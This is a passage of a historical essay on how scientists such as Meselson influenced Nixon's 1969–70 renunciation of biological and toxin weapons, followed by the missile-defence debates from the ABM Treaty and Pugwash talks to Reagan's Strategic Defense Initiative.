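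Doty seems to have been closer to Kissinger. He wrote to Kissinger about these weapons in October 1969, according to the index of letters in the Meselson CBW Archive's *1969*, and in a telephone record from 1970 the two men joke about breakfast television and plan a private trip to Moscow. The same index shows that Meselson also pursued other routes in 1969, writing to senators, journalists, British officials and army officers. He turned down a post in the new administration, and in June Kissinger thanked him for a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's new novel about a lethal microbe.

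### Laird asks for a review

Public and congressional concern about chemical weapons, rather than Meselson, prompted the review. In March 1968, some 6,000 sheep died in Utah after the army tested nerve gas nearby. Early in 1969, the public learned that the army planned to send old gas weapons across the country by train and sink them at sea. Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, began asking the Pentagon what else it was doing. Melvin Laird, the new Secretary of Defense, had spent sixteen years in the House of Representatives and foresaw the political trouble.

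At the end of April Laird asked Kissinger for an immediate National Security Council review of chemical and biological weapons. Kissinger passed the request to Nixon, who ordered the study, National Security Study Memorandum 59, on 28 May. According to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the official records, Laird told his officials at a staff meeting that summer to stop using the abbreviation "CBW" because he thought it lumped together two separate programmes, chemical warfare and biological research.

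On 25 July, Meselson and Doty chaired a day-long meeting at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The 29 participants included James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, an official from the arms control agency, and Michael Guhin, who handled chemical and biological weapons on Kissinger's staff. Joseph Slater (1969), the president of the Salk Institute, which co-sponsored the meeting, sent Kissinger a four-page report in August. The group thought a limited stock of chemical weapons in Europe might be reasonable while the Soviet Union had one, but judged that biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent. James Wiggins, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, had proposed that the United States announce a unilateral ban on using, making, stockpiling or even researching biological weapons.

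This letter reached Kissinger three months before Nixon did most of what Wiggins proposed. Kissinger answered that he would consider the suggestions, but did not say what he thought of them.

Five days after the meeting, Guhin wrote to Meselson about a paper on the Geneva Protocol, and Meselson sent Kissinger *The United States and the Geneva Protocol* in September. He explained that a light aircraft could carry enough germs to kill people over several thousand square miles. A city's defenders would need masks or filtered shelters, and a warning that no instrument could yet give. But the United States had "no need to rely on lethal germ weapons", he argued, because its nuclear forces could already destroy populations, and its main interest was to keep other countries from acquiring them. Incapacitating germs might kill far more people than intended, or make too few soldiers ill to matter.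 And since the plants that made them could also make lethal ones, other countries would have no reason to believe that the Americans were making only the milder kind.

In this paper Meselson asked only for a treaty promise not to use the weapons first. The advice to destroy them reached Nixon through official channels, and Meselson contributed to that too.

### The scientists' panel and the divided Pentagon

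The President's Science Advisory Committee had a panel on chemical and biological weapons that included Meselson, Doty and Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had designed the device exploded in the Mike test of 1952. The panel found that biological weapons were slow, hard to control and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. It recommended that the United States give them up, destroy its stocks and keep only research for defence. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, adopted this position and, unlike Meselson, had a seat at the meetings.

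The Pentagon could not agree on a single reply. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the weapons, and Laird's civilian analysts saw little use for them. In August Laird told Warren Nutter, the assistant secretary responsible, that he wanted every view included and wished to see the policy papers as his staff wrote them. He added by hand that he had requested the study himself and was "most interested in it". The Pentagon's contribution was so late that Kissinger extended the deadline to October.

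On 30 October Kissinger's Review Group, which checked studies before they went to the president, sent the combined paper back. According to the minutes released by the Nixon Library (2019), the group wanted the officials to sort the paper's eleven issues into biological warfare, chemical warfare and the Geneva Protocol, and to explain the difference between offensive and defensive research. Separating the subjects let Nixon give up biological weapons without having to settle the argument about gas. The officials delivered the revised report, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), on 10 November.

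A week later, Kissinger summarised the choices for Nixon, who could keep all the biological weapons, keep only the incapacitating ones, continue research on both attack and defence, or limit research to defence, with just enough offensive work to avoid being surprised. Supporters of the weapons said that they helped to deter a germ attack, that stocks would take a long time to rebuild, and that incapacitating germs might help in operations such as an amphibious landing. Opponents replied that nuclear weapons already deterred germ attacks and that nobody could predict what the germs would do. They added that incapacitating germs would be useful mainly in a first strike, which most countries would consider illegal. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs favoured limiting research to defence, and Kissinger recommended it.

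### The meeting of 18 November

The National Security Council met in the Cabinet Room for an hour and three-quarters. Nixon began by saying that they had little real knowledge of the subject. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, had prepared to say that he also knew very little about Soviet biological weapons.

Wheeler argued for keeping the stocks and the plant because they were cheap, the United States could not verify what its enemies had, and being unable to respond would be a catastrophe. DuBridge pointed out that germs would work poorly in retaliation. The disease from an attack might take two weeks to appear, a reply in kind would take effect about two weeks after that, and nobody knew how far an epidemic would spread.

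Laird then argued for renouncing biological weapons, but he spent most of his time on chemical weapons. "CW and BW should not be put together," he said, meaning chemical and biological warfare. He thought that people who opposed germ weapons also attacked gas, which the country needed for deterrence, and that biological weapons deterred nobody. He wanted to continue research on immunisation and prepare a plan for explaining the decision to Congress and the public. The evening before, he had told Kissinger that the public could support biological research but that nobody could support biological warfare.

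At the meeting, Wheeler said the Joint Chiefs did not feel as strongly about biological weapons as about chemical ones and would like a minimal programme "pointed to defense". The Chiefs had been the only formal opponents of renunciation, and they dropped their opposition before the president decided.

Nixon asked for a simple, positive statement within 48 hours that would present the decision as an example of the right leadership that also protected national security. At breakfast on 25 November he explained the decision to members of Congress, and then he announced it. The United States would give up every method of biological warfare, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. It would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons, though it would keep them for retaliation, and Nixon would ask the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol. Kissinger sent the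 departments their orders that day in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which also abolished the term "CBW", as Laird had wanted since the summer.

Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled asking the president whether to keep a few biological weapons as a deterrent. "We'll never use the damn germs," Nixon answered, adding that he would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons. This account comes from a memoir, but it matches the argument in Kissinger's memorandum.

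### The telephone call that evening

Kissinger and Meselson spoke by telephone at half past six on 25 November, and Kissinger's office kept a summary of the call. Meselson was delighted. He had already told the New York Times and the Washington Post that the decisions were sound, though he thought the government should keep an open mind about chemical weapons.

Kissinger complained that his White House colleagues must not get the idea that whenever they made a difficult move, "the liberals judge them for not going the extra mile". He also mentioned that William Fulbright, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, remembered Meselson's testimony to the committee that spring.

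Meselson asked whether his paper had been useful. Kissinger said it had, because it showed the "outside and inside communities working together", and because they had worked quietly, which made it "hard to mobilize objection".

Kissinger's comment, recorded on the day of the decision, is direct evidence from the official who ran the review. But he was talking to a pleased acquaintance who had just asked for a compliment, and he did not say that the paper had changed anybody's mind. He praised its political value: a respected biologist had helped the White House in private and was now defending it in the newspapers. Meselson sent Nixon a telegram of congratulation the next day. In December Kissinger gave Nixon a summary of the praise for the decision, quoting Meselson, Doty and Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser. Such scientists seldom praised Nixon during the Vietnam War.

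Working quietly also kept the subject away from people who might have fought for the weapons. The 1967 public petition had produced no visible effect. The 1969 review took six months, and the Joint Chiefs' allies in Congress heard the result at breakfast on the day of the announcement.

### Three ways to treat toxins

Nixon had not mentioned toxins, and the departments soon disagreed about whether he had given them up. Because toxins cannot reproduce, some officials classed them as chemicals. But the only practical way to make the toxins the army wanted was to grow bacteria and extract the poison, in plants that could also make germ weapons. After the New York Times reported the disagreement in December, Kissinger ordered another study.

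The officials offered Nixon three options, and the recommendations divided as follows.

| Option | What the United States could still do | Who favoured it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Make, store and retaliate with any toxin, whether from bacteria or from chemical synthesis | Admiral Thomas Moorer of the Joint Chiefs |
| II | Make, store and retaliate with synthetic toxins only | David Packard, Laird's deputy; DuBridge; Kissinger, in writing |
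| III | Research on defence only | Elliot Richardson of the State Department; Gerard Smith of the arms control agency; Frank Shakespeare, whose agency explained American policy abroad |

Keeping only synthetic toxins, an apparent compromise, would have allowed or forbidden an identical weapon depending on how it was made, because a synthetic toxin is the same substance as its natural counterpart. No chemist had yet synthesised a toxin the army wanted, and officials thought that doing so would take at least three to five years. Another country could also grow toxins in bacteria and claim to have synthesised them.

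Kissinger discussed the military case for toxins at the Review Group's meeting on 29 January 1970, according to the minutes, which Mauroni also reprints. Vincent McRae, from DuBridge's office, told him that gas masks gave good protection against toxins, so toxins would be useful mainly to the side that attacked first. Kissinger observed that the United States had renounced first use. An enemy who had used toxins would already be wearing masks, so toxins would be a poor way to retaliate. Shakespeare said that keeping toxins would undo the effect of Nixon's November statement.

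Kissinger agreed that the military argument was weak, but he worried about giving up all toxins. If Nixon renounced a weapon that chemists could make, people would ask why he did not renounce the other chemical weapons. He also doubted that the government could separate toxins from other chemical weapons without checking whether each substance in its chemical arsenal occurred in nature.

### Meselson's paper on toxins

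Meselson had already sent Kissinger an eight-page paper, *What Policy for Toxins?*, on 20 January, and he revised it two days later. Unlike the September paper, it addressed the exact choice the president had to make.

Meselson first explained that toxins do not spread from person to person, but that many bacteria make people ill by producing toxins inside the body, as in anthrax, cholera, diphtheria and tetanus. A person who inhales the toxin alone can develop much the same disease. He then reviewed the definitions and rejected them as a guide. American military writers had until recently classed toxins as biological weapons, while a United Nations report classed them as chemical. He advised the government to decide according to what it wanted to achieve. Since it had already promised not to use such weapons first, it only had to decide whether to keep toxins for retaliation and whether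 to develop them.

The longest part of Meselson's paper compared toxins with nerve gas, which the army already had in quantity. Nerve gas acts fast and passes through the skin, so enemy soldiers must wear heavy protective suits that slow them down. Many toxins act slowly and do not pass through the skin, so a mask is enough. If the purpose of retaliation was to burden enemy troops as their gas burdened American troops, toxins would do it badly, while killing large numbers of unprotected civilians. The only advantage Meselson could find was weight, since a small quantity of a well-developed toxin might cover the same area as tens of tons of nerve gas munitions. But the army was using thousands of tons of ordinary munitions a day in Vietnam, so the saving would hardly matter.

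He then returned to the argument he had formed at Fort Detrick. No country seemed to have toxin weapons ready for use. Because such weapons could cover large areas cheaply, they would help poorer countries more than the United States, and a country without nuclear weapons might use them to threaten whole cities. An American toxin programme would also keep Pine Bluff operating and part of Fort Detrick secret, which would give foreigners reason to doubt that the germ programme had ended.

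In his last argument, Meselson warned that Nixon would lose the credit he had won in November if he kept toxins. He quoted a Washington Post editorial of 9 January, which said, "He can scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism." Meselson misremembered this line when he later retold the story, but his paper gives the newspaper's words and the date.

Meselson wanted the United States to give up chemical weapons too, but in the paper he accepted the army's case for nerve gas "without challenge" so that he could compare toxins with nerve gas. An official who believed in nerve gas could therefore agree with the whole paper, and one who worried about Nixon's reputation could agree with its last two pages without understanding the chemistry.

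### Kissinger's advice and Nixon's choice

Kissinger thanked Meselson on 27 January and passed the paper to his staff. On 9 February Guhin prepared him for a meeting with Meselson planned for the 11th. He attached the paper and an outline of its main points, which included the line about typhoid and botulism. Guhin suggested that if Meselson brought up toxins, Kissinger should ask him how he would draw a lasting line between them and other chemicals. Kissinger's staff had evidently read the paper carefully, but the difficulty of drawing that line still troubled them.

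Around the same time, they finished Kissinger's memorandum to the president. It is undated, but a colleague sent it to him for review on 10 February. Kissinger recommended keeping the right to make synthetic toxins. He was not convinced that they would be useful, but research was at an early stage, and he feared that giving them up would expose the whole chemical programme to attack.

Nixon initialled his approval of the draft orders. Someone wrote "Option III" above his initials, in handwriting that the State Department's editors could not identify. On 14 February the White House announced that the United States was giving up all toxin weapons, however they were made. The formal order followed on 20 February.

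The documents do not settle whether Nixon overruled Kissinger or Kissinger changed his advice after the memorandum was drafted. Meselson favoured the second explanation when he wrote to Ferguson in 2010, saying that the record showed Kissinger recommending renunciation of toxins "in the end". But in the signed memorandum Kissinger recommended the opposite, so any change must have come afterwards, perhaps in conversation. Packard was still recommending the synthetic option on 12 February, so the Pentagon had not changed its position two days before the announcement. Meselson's appointment with Kissinger was the day before that. Guhin's briefing shows only that the two men planned to meet, and he expected them to talk mainly about tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

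### Laird's reasons and Meselson's share

There is a good case that Nixon would have renounced biological weapons in 1969 even if Meselson had not been involved. Laird had asked for the review and wanted renunciation. The Joint Chiefs were not prepared to fight for their small programme, which every other agency opposed by the day of the decision. Nixon was under attack over Vietnam and wanted an announcement that would show him in a different light. Hundreds of thousands of people had marched against the war in Washington three days before the council met. Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons that summer, and Charles Yost, Nixon's ambassador to the United Nations, had warned Kissinger that the American delegation would be in difficulty without a policy.

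The sheep deaths help explain why the review took place, but not its result. Nerve gas had killed the sheep, and the old weapons on the trains were gas as well, so public anger was directed mostly at chemical weapons, which Nixon kept. Laird's plan makes sense of this. By separating biological from chemical weapons and giving up the biological ones, which soldiers valued less, he could hope to save the chemical ones. Mauroni, a former army chemical officer, thinks Nixon intended this too, and that it largely failed because Congress kept treating the two together.

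Scientists helped to build the case that Laird and DuBridge presented to the council in November. DuBridge's objections came from the panel's report, and Laird could call biological weapons useless as a deterrent partly because scientists and his own analysts had been saying so. But Meselson was one of several people making these points, including Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist with a column in the Washington Post, and Han Swyter, an analyst who had just left Laird's department. Nobody on the council used an argument that only Meselson had made, so his advice probably did not determine the decision but made it easier to take and defend.

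The evidence for Meselson's influence is strongest in the toxin decision. His paper addressed the choice directly while it was still open, and Kissinger's staff summarised it for him. Nixon then did what Meselson had recommended, against the advice of the Pentagon, the science adviser and Kissinger's own memorandum. Laird's wish to protect chemical weapons cannot explain Nixon's choice, because officials who shared that wish wanted to keep synthetic toxins. But Richardson, Smith and Shakespeare gave Nixon the same advice as Meselson through official channels, and the Post had published the most quotable argument before Meselson repeated it. Nixon might have made the same choice without Meselson's paper, but the outcome was much less certain than that of the November decision on biological weapons.

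Kissinger and his staff thought well of Meselson afterwards. In October 1970 Colonel Robert Behr, through whom Guhin's memoranda passed, described him to a colleague as a liberal who opposed these weapons but had been "candid and helpful to us". In January 1971 Kissinger told McGeorge Bundy, by then president of the Ford Foundation, that he used Meselson as an example of "how concerned scientists can solve a problem". Meselson would soon need that goodwill, because he was pressing Kissinger about Vietnam.

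### The convention and the Soviet programme

The army destroyed its stocks, and in 1971 the plant at Pine Bluff became a government centre for research on poisons, as Meselson had hoped. The CIA did not fully obey, and in 1975 Senate investigators found that one of its officers had kept about eleven grams of shellfish toxin in a laboratory in Washington.

The American renunciation made a treaty much easier to negotiate. The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, as Laird had feared, but it dropped that demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, make or store biological agents or toxins for hostile purposes, and the ban covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". The United States could not have accepted that wording if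 Nixon had kept the right to make synthetic toxins.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Kissinger had warned Nixon in 1969 that Britain's draft did not provide for on-site inspections. A vaccine plant looks much like one that makes germ weapons, and a government can hide a dangerous quantity of germs in a small building. The American government could accept a treaty without inspections because it had already decided that it did not need the weapons, even if another country kept them.

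The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons. Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, its leaders set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug enterprise and eventually employed tens of thousands of people on germ weapons. Meselson had predicted in *What Policy for Toxins?* that if the United States convincingly renounced biological weapons, their advocates in other countries would lose their usual argument, that the other side was making them, but this did not happen in the Soviet Union. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans had merely hidden their programme better.

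In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory and demanded an explanation. Meselson, whom the CIA consulted, thought the Soviet account plausible and said so for years. In 1992, after President Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged that the military was responsible, Meselson took a team to the city to interview the victims' families. They mapped where each victim had been on Monday 2 April, and in 1994 they reported that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

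## Missile defence, from the treaty of 1972 to the Soviet reply to Star Wars, 1965–1988

While Meselson was arguing against germ weapons, several physicists were arguing against a weapon meant to save lives. They had to explain why a government should leave its cities undefended. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radar to find incoming warheads and fires interceptors to destroy them. In the 1960s the interceptors carried nuclear explosives, because engineers could not steer them accurately enough to hit a warhead directly. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted strict limits on missile defence in 1972, and eleven years later Reagan reopened the question of whether to build one.

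### The case against missile defence

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and its warhead spends most of that time in space. With no air to slow it, a light balloon travels just as a heavy warhead does. An attacker can release dozens of metal-coated balloons, or put the warhead inside one, and radar operators cannot tell which object holds the warhead. The atmosphere slows the light objects and exposes the warhead, but only about a minute then remains before impact. Interceptors launched that late can protect only the area around their launch site.

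An attacker can also blind the radar. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere knocks electrons off atoms, and the loose electrons absorb and bend radar waves. Operators may be unable to see through a large region of sky for several minutes. The attacker can explode an early warhead to do this, and the defender's own nuclear interceptors have the same effect. The attacker can instead saturate the system by sending more objects than the radars can track or the interceptors can reach.

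Saturation makes the contest depend on money. If an interceptor destroys its target 80 per cent of the time, a defender who fires two at every object will miss 4 per cent of them (0.2 × 0.2). As illustrative prices, an interceptor might cost $5 million including its share of the radars, a warhead $10 million including its share of the missile, and a decoy $250,000. The defender's bill divided by the attacker's is n(1 + d)I ÷ (W + dD), where n is the number of interceptors fired at each object, d is the number of decoys per warhead, and I, W and D are the prices of an interceptor, a warhead and a decoy.

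| Attack with 100 warheads | Interceptors needed | Defender pays | Attacker pays | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No decoys | 200 | $1 billion | $1 billion | 1 to 1 |
| Four decoys per warhead | 1,000 | $5 billion | $1.1 billion | 4.5 to 1 |
| Nine decoys per warhead | 2,000 | $10 billion | $1.2 billion | 8 to 1 |

In every row about four warheads get through, and each could destroy much of a city. Short-range interceptors make the problem worse, because the attacker can aim all 100 warheads at one city. A country with ten cities to protect would need 200 interceptors at each, or 2,000 in all, even if the attacker used no decoys.

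Missile silos are easier to defend than cities, because only some of them need to survive. A defence may also work better against a small nuclear power that lacks good decoys. General Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that even a leaky defence was worth having. According to Time's *The ABM*, he estimated that a full system could save 50 to 80 million more Americans in a general nuclear war. The physicists replied that the Soviet Union would see the system being built and add enough warheads to cancel its effect, but this was a prediction about Soviet leaders, which they could not prove with physics.

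### The advice to Johnson

Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer, had directed the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which paid for much of the American research on missile defence. In December 1965 he and Murray Gell-Mann, a theoretical physicist, argued against deployment in a paper called *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Arms Race*. Herken reprints it in the book that contains *A Vested Interest in This Field*. That same month Spurgeon Keeny, by then on the National Security Council staff, told Johnson's national security adviser that the new Soviet defences did not seem to be a realistic threat. The State Department's Office of the Historian quotes his next line: "this isn't to say you shouldn't still be scared."

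Other experts advised the Pentagon to build a missile defence. In September 1966 the Defense Science Board's *Report of the Task Force on Ballistic Missile Defense* (1966) said that it was confined to technical questions, but that there appeared to be a need for deployment. The Soviet Union was already putting a defence around its cities. On 6 December McNamara and the Joint Chiefs met Johnson in Texas, and the Office of the Historian's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966) list missile defence among five major issues on which they still disagreed.

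Early in January 1967 McNamara brought Johnson to meet the Joint Chiefs and all four men who had served as White House science adviser: Killian, Kistiakowsky, Wiesner and Hornig. York, Brown and Foster, who had each run the Pentagon's research, came too. York later recalled that Johnson asked whether a defence against a Soviet attack would work and whether he should build one, and that every scientist said no. They agreed less about a small system to defend against China. Three of the seven had directed Livermore, so Johnson was hearing from weapons designers as well as supporters of arms control.

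McNamara already agreed with the scientists and had been making their case. The meeting probably helped him most as a counterweight to the Joint Chiefs. Johnson budgeted money for a system but delayed deploying it while he sought talks with Moscow. In June he met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, where Kosygin argued in favour of missile defences. That September McNamara announced Sentinel, a thin system meant to stop 20 or 30 Chinese missiles. Time described this as a partial surrender to critics who were ready to accuse Johnson of allowing a missile gap. The scientists had helped to prevent a full system against the Soviet Union, but Johnson had still approved a limited one.

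### A tied vote in the Senate

Garwin and Bethe took the argument to the public in March 1968 with an article in Scientific American. *Anti-Ballistic-Missile Systems* described decoys, radar blackout and saturation without using secret information, and argued that even China could defeat Sentinel cheaply. Senators and their staff could now question officials about matters that had been largely confined to classified studies. The army meanwhile chose sites near large cities, and people in the suburbs of Boston, Chicago and Seattle objected to having nuclear missiles near their homes.

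In March 1969 Bethe and Ruina testified to a Senate subcommittee. They objected mainly to Spartan, the long-range interceptor, which would have to pick out warheads in space. According to Time, Bethe accepted the idea of using Sprint, the short-range interceptor, to protect the silos of Minuteman, the main American long-range missile. Days later, on 14 March, Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used the same equipment mostly to defend silos. The change moved the missiles away from the suburbs and adopted the one use Bethe had been willing to support. The Federation of American Scientists (1969) said on 20 March that it also opposed the revised system.

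The critics now had to argue that equipment designed for cities was wrong for silos. PSAC's military panel agreed. Lynn (1970), in *PSAC Strategic Military Panel Comments on Minuteman ABM Defense*, told Kissinger that the panel considered Safeguard's components inferior to other systems the army was studying.

Safeguard also had eminent defenders, including Teller, the physicist Eugene Wigner and Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND. George Rathjens, a former Pentagon scientist, had calculated that enough Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet attack without any defence, and Wohlstetter disputed his calculations. In 1971 a committee of the Operations Research Society of America sided largely with Wohlstetter and criticised the analysis by Safeguard's opponents.

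On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew then voted against the amendment. Senators had seldom come so close to refusing a president a major weapon. The scientists supplied the technical case, but anger about the Vietnam War and missiles near people's homes probably accounted for some of the votes to stop Safeguard.

### Pugwash and the Moscow talks

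The Soviet Union had intercepted a ballistic missile in 1961 and was building a defence around Moscow, so American restraint alone would not have produced a treaty. Many American physicists took their argument to Soviet colleagues through the Pugwash conferences, private meetings of scientists from East and West that Rotblat had helped to start in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash.

Doty, the biochemist who had recommended Meselson to the arms control agency, ran a smaller group that could go into more detail, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' Soviet-American Disarmament Study. The Academy's *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)* records that the group first met in June 1964 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Mikhail Millionshchikov, the vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, arranged the Soviet side.

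Many American participants believed that they had changed Soviet minds. Von Hippel says in *Arms Control Physics* that Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, heard the American case in 1964 and later helped to persuade their government to accept it. Some Soviet scientists agreed. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* describes a 1983 letter in which a group in the Soviet Academy recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defences were futile. The group was asking the Americans for help against Reagan's plans, so it had a reason to credit them generously. Millionshchikov made a larger claim in a draft report to the Academy in September 1972, which ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, has quoted. He listed the ABM Treaty, the test ban of 1963 and the Biological Weapons Convention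 among the results of Pugwash proposals. The origins of the test ban and the convention suggest that he credited Pugwash with too much.

The best evidence from the time is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967), the record of a meeting in Moscow on 28–30 December 1967, six months after Glassboro. Doty brought Wiesner, Ruina, Rathjens and Kissinger, who was still at Harvard. Officials had briefed the Americans in Washington beforehand. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), most of those at the briefing thought the most useful result would be getting the Soviet government to agree to official talks.

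The Soviet scientists had not been persuaded. Aleksandr Shchukin, a radio engineer who advised the government on military technology, argued that missile defence was moral at any level of armament. A system thin enough not to disturb the nuclear balance, he said, would be a "cobweb" that stopped nothing. Millionshchikov recalled that when Ruina had proposed banning defences in 1964, the Soviet side had not thought the idea worth analysing, because memories of the destruction of the Second World War were too fresh. He was pleased that the Americans were now willing to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, as the Soviet side had always wanted. But he thought it too early to take the matter to his government, where officials would examine him like a student and he would not have the answers.

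### Why Moscow changed its position

Moscow had already been exploring the idea. Timerbaev (2023), a Soviet diplomat who took part, recalls the episode in *On Libya Antimissile defense*. American officials had been raising missile defence with Soviet representatives since January 1964, when William Foster, the director of the arms control agency, suggested to Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin that both countries give it up. Foster estimated that a major system would cost $15 billion to $20 billion, according to Dobrynin's memoirs, quoted in Nazarkin (2021).

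Kirill Novikov, a senior official in the Foreign Ministry, doubted that anyone could build an effective defence of the whole country, and expected that trying would provoke the Americans into building more missiles. He had Timerbaev collect all American approaches, including those made to Soviet scientists at Pugwash meetings. In late 1965 or early 1966 Timerbaev took the matter to Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, who signed a request that the Politburo order a study. Shchukin summoned Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times to ask, somewhat sarcastically, how anyone could forbid defence. But on 18 March 1966 Moscow told Dobrynin to sound out the Americans about limiting defences and offensive missiles together.

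Kosygin's defence of these weapons in 1967 therefore does not reliably show what his government was considering in private. The Pugwash discussions were only part of the file that reached Gromyko, and Timerbaev had good reason to emphasise his own ministry's role. In July 1968 the two governments announced that they would negotiate. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks until late 1969.

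By then Soviet leaders had other reasons to want a limit. The Moscow system was expensive, American missiles with several warheads could overwhelm it, and the Senate had just allowed Nixon to build Safeguard, which American industry might have expanded faster than the Soviet Union could expand its own system. According to the National Security Archive, Nixon's officials valued a treaty because it could check the growth of the Soviet missile force. Shchukin, who had mocked the idea of forbidding defence, became one of the Soviet negotiators.

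Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors each, and banned defences of the whole national territory and any based at sea, in the air or in space. The two countries reduced the limit to one site each in 1974. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and American war plans continued to include massive strikes on it, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). The United States completed its site in North Dakota and closed it in 1976 after a few months.

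Historians still disagree about how much credit Pugwash deserves. Kraft (2018) thinks it arguably changed the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly. A reader commenting on the case study *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* asked whether its author had chosen Pugwash because it was among the most successful such dialogues. The question is fair, since a Soviet scientist in Moscow in 1967 complained that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal. The private talks probably gave Soviet scientists the arguments that their officials later needed, and showed the Americans that Moscow would bargain only over offensive and defensive weapons together. A treaty could well have been signed without the talks, though perhaps later.

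### The proposal to stop testing multiple warheads

In Moscow, Shchukin had asked whether missile defence had caused the Americans to develop multiple warheads, and Rathjens said that it had. A MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) lets one missile send warheads to several places, so it can swamp a defence or destroy several silos. If each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, an attacker uses at least one missile for every silo it destroys. With three warheads on each missile, the attacker can aim at all 1,000 silos with 334 missiles and keep the rest.

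On 2 June 1969 Rathjens and Ruina sent Kissinger a memorandum entitled *A Moratorium on the Testing of Multiple Warheads*. The proposed halt would have covered missile flights, not nuclear explosions, and it was attractive because it could be verified. Radars and ships could observe a missile releasing warheads in flight, but no satellite could count the warheads on a missile in its silo. American engineers had begun flight tests the previous August, so there was little time left to stop.

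Rathjens and Ruina knew Kissinger personally, and within days of Nixon's order for the review of germ weapons they wrote to ask him to give up MIRVs. The Joint Chiefs cared little about their biological programme, but they wanted MIRVs, which were nearly ready and in which the United States led, and the tests continued. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge a joint suspension. The administration offered Moscow a ban that required inspections of Soviet missile sites, and Moscow refused. The first American missiles with MIRVs entered service that June, and Soviet tests followed in 1973. Kissinger told reporters in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

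The ABM Treaty then removed the main justification for MIRVs, but both countries went on building them. At the Moscow meeting Anatoly Blagonravov, a Soviet weapons specialist, had said that engineers would keep improving missiles whatever happened to defences. He was closer to the truth than the Americans, who had presented MIRVs as a reaction to Soviet defences.

### Why Nixon abolished PSAC

PSAC had been useful to Nixon on biological weapons, but some of its members also opposed him in public. In 1969 Garwin chaired a panel that advised against the supersonic transport, an airliner that the government was paying industry to develop. The White House kept the report secret and went on asking Congress for the money. In 1970 Garwin testified against the aircraft, relying on public information, and Congress ended the funding the following year. The notes to *Advice and Dissent* describe the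 lawsuit that environmental campaigners brought to obtain the report.

Advisers had testified before, but in support of the president. The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors* quotes Kistiakowsky telling Wiesner he had felt "vague qualms" when the Kennedy administration asked him to speak for the test ban treaty. Garwin and his colleagues believed they could advise the president in private and still speak as citizens. Nixon's staff considered this disloyal.

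After his re-election in November 1972 Nixon accepted the resignations of PSAC's members and appointed no successors. In January 1973 he announced the end of the White House science office and gave its duties to the director of the National Science Foundation. He said he wanted a smaller White House staff, which may have been part of the reason. Kissinger had also assembled his own technical advisers by then. But the disputes over missile defence and the airliner explain why few people in the White House defended the committee. Bridger writes that later administrations drew more of their advisers from military and industrial work and often expected them to endorse decisions already made. Congress restored a White House science office in 1976 but did not create a panel as independent as PSAC.

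### Teller and Reagan

Teller could reach Reagan directly, without going through a committee. He had briefed Reagan on missile defence at Livermore in 1967, soon after Reagan became governor of California. In 1981 Reagan appointed George Keyworth, a physicist whom Teller had recommended, as his science adviser. In September 1982 Teller went to the Oval Office to promote the X-ray laser, which would turn part of the energy of a nuclear explosion in space into beams that could destroy missiles. Livermore had tested the principle underground but was far from having a weapon.

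In a speech on 23 March 1983, Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The speech led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. The proposal came directly out of a February meeting at which the Joint Chiefs told Reagan that they favoured more work on defence. Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser, then drafted the passage with a few aides, who called it the "insert". Keyworth learned of it only days before the speech. Reagan wanted a non-nuclear defence, but the X-ray laser was a nuclear weapon.

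Teller had probably strengthened a hope Reagan already held and given him a famous physicist to cite. No one had put the proposal to a body like PSAC, whose members would have asked about decoys.

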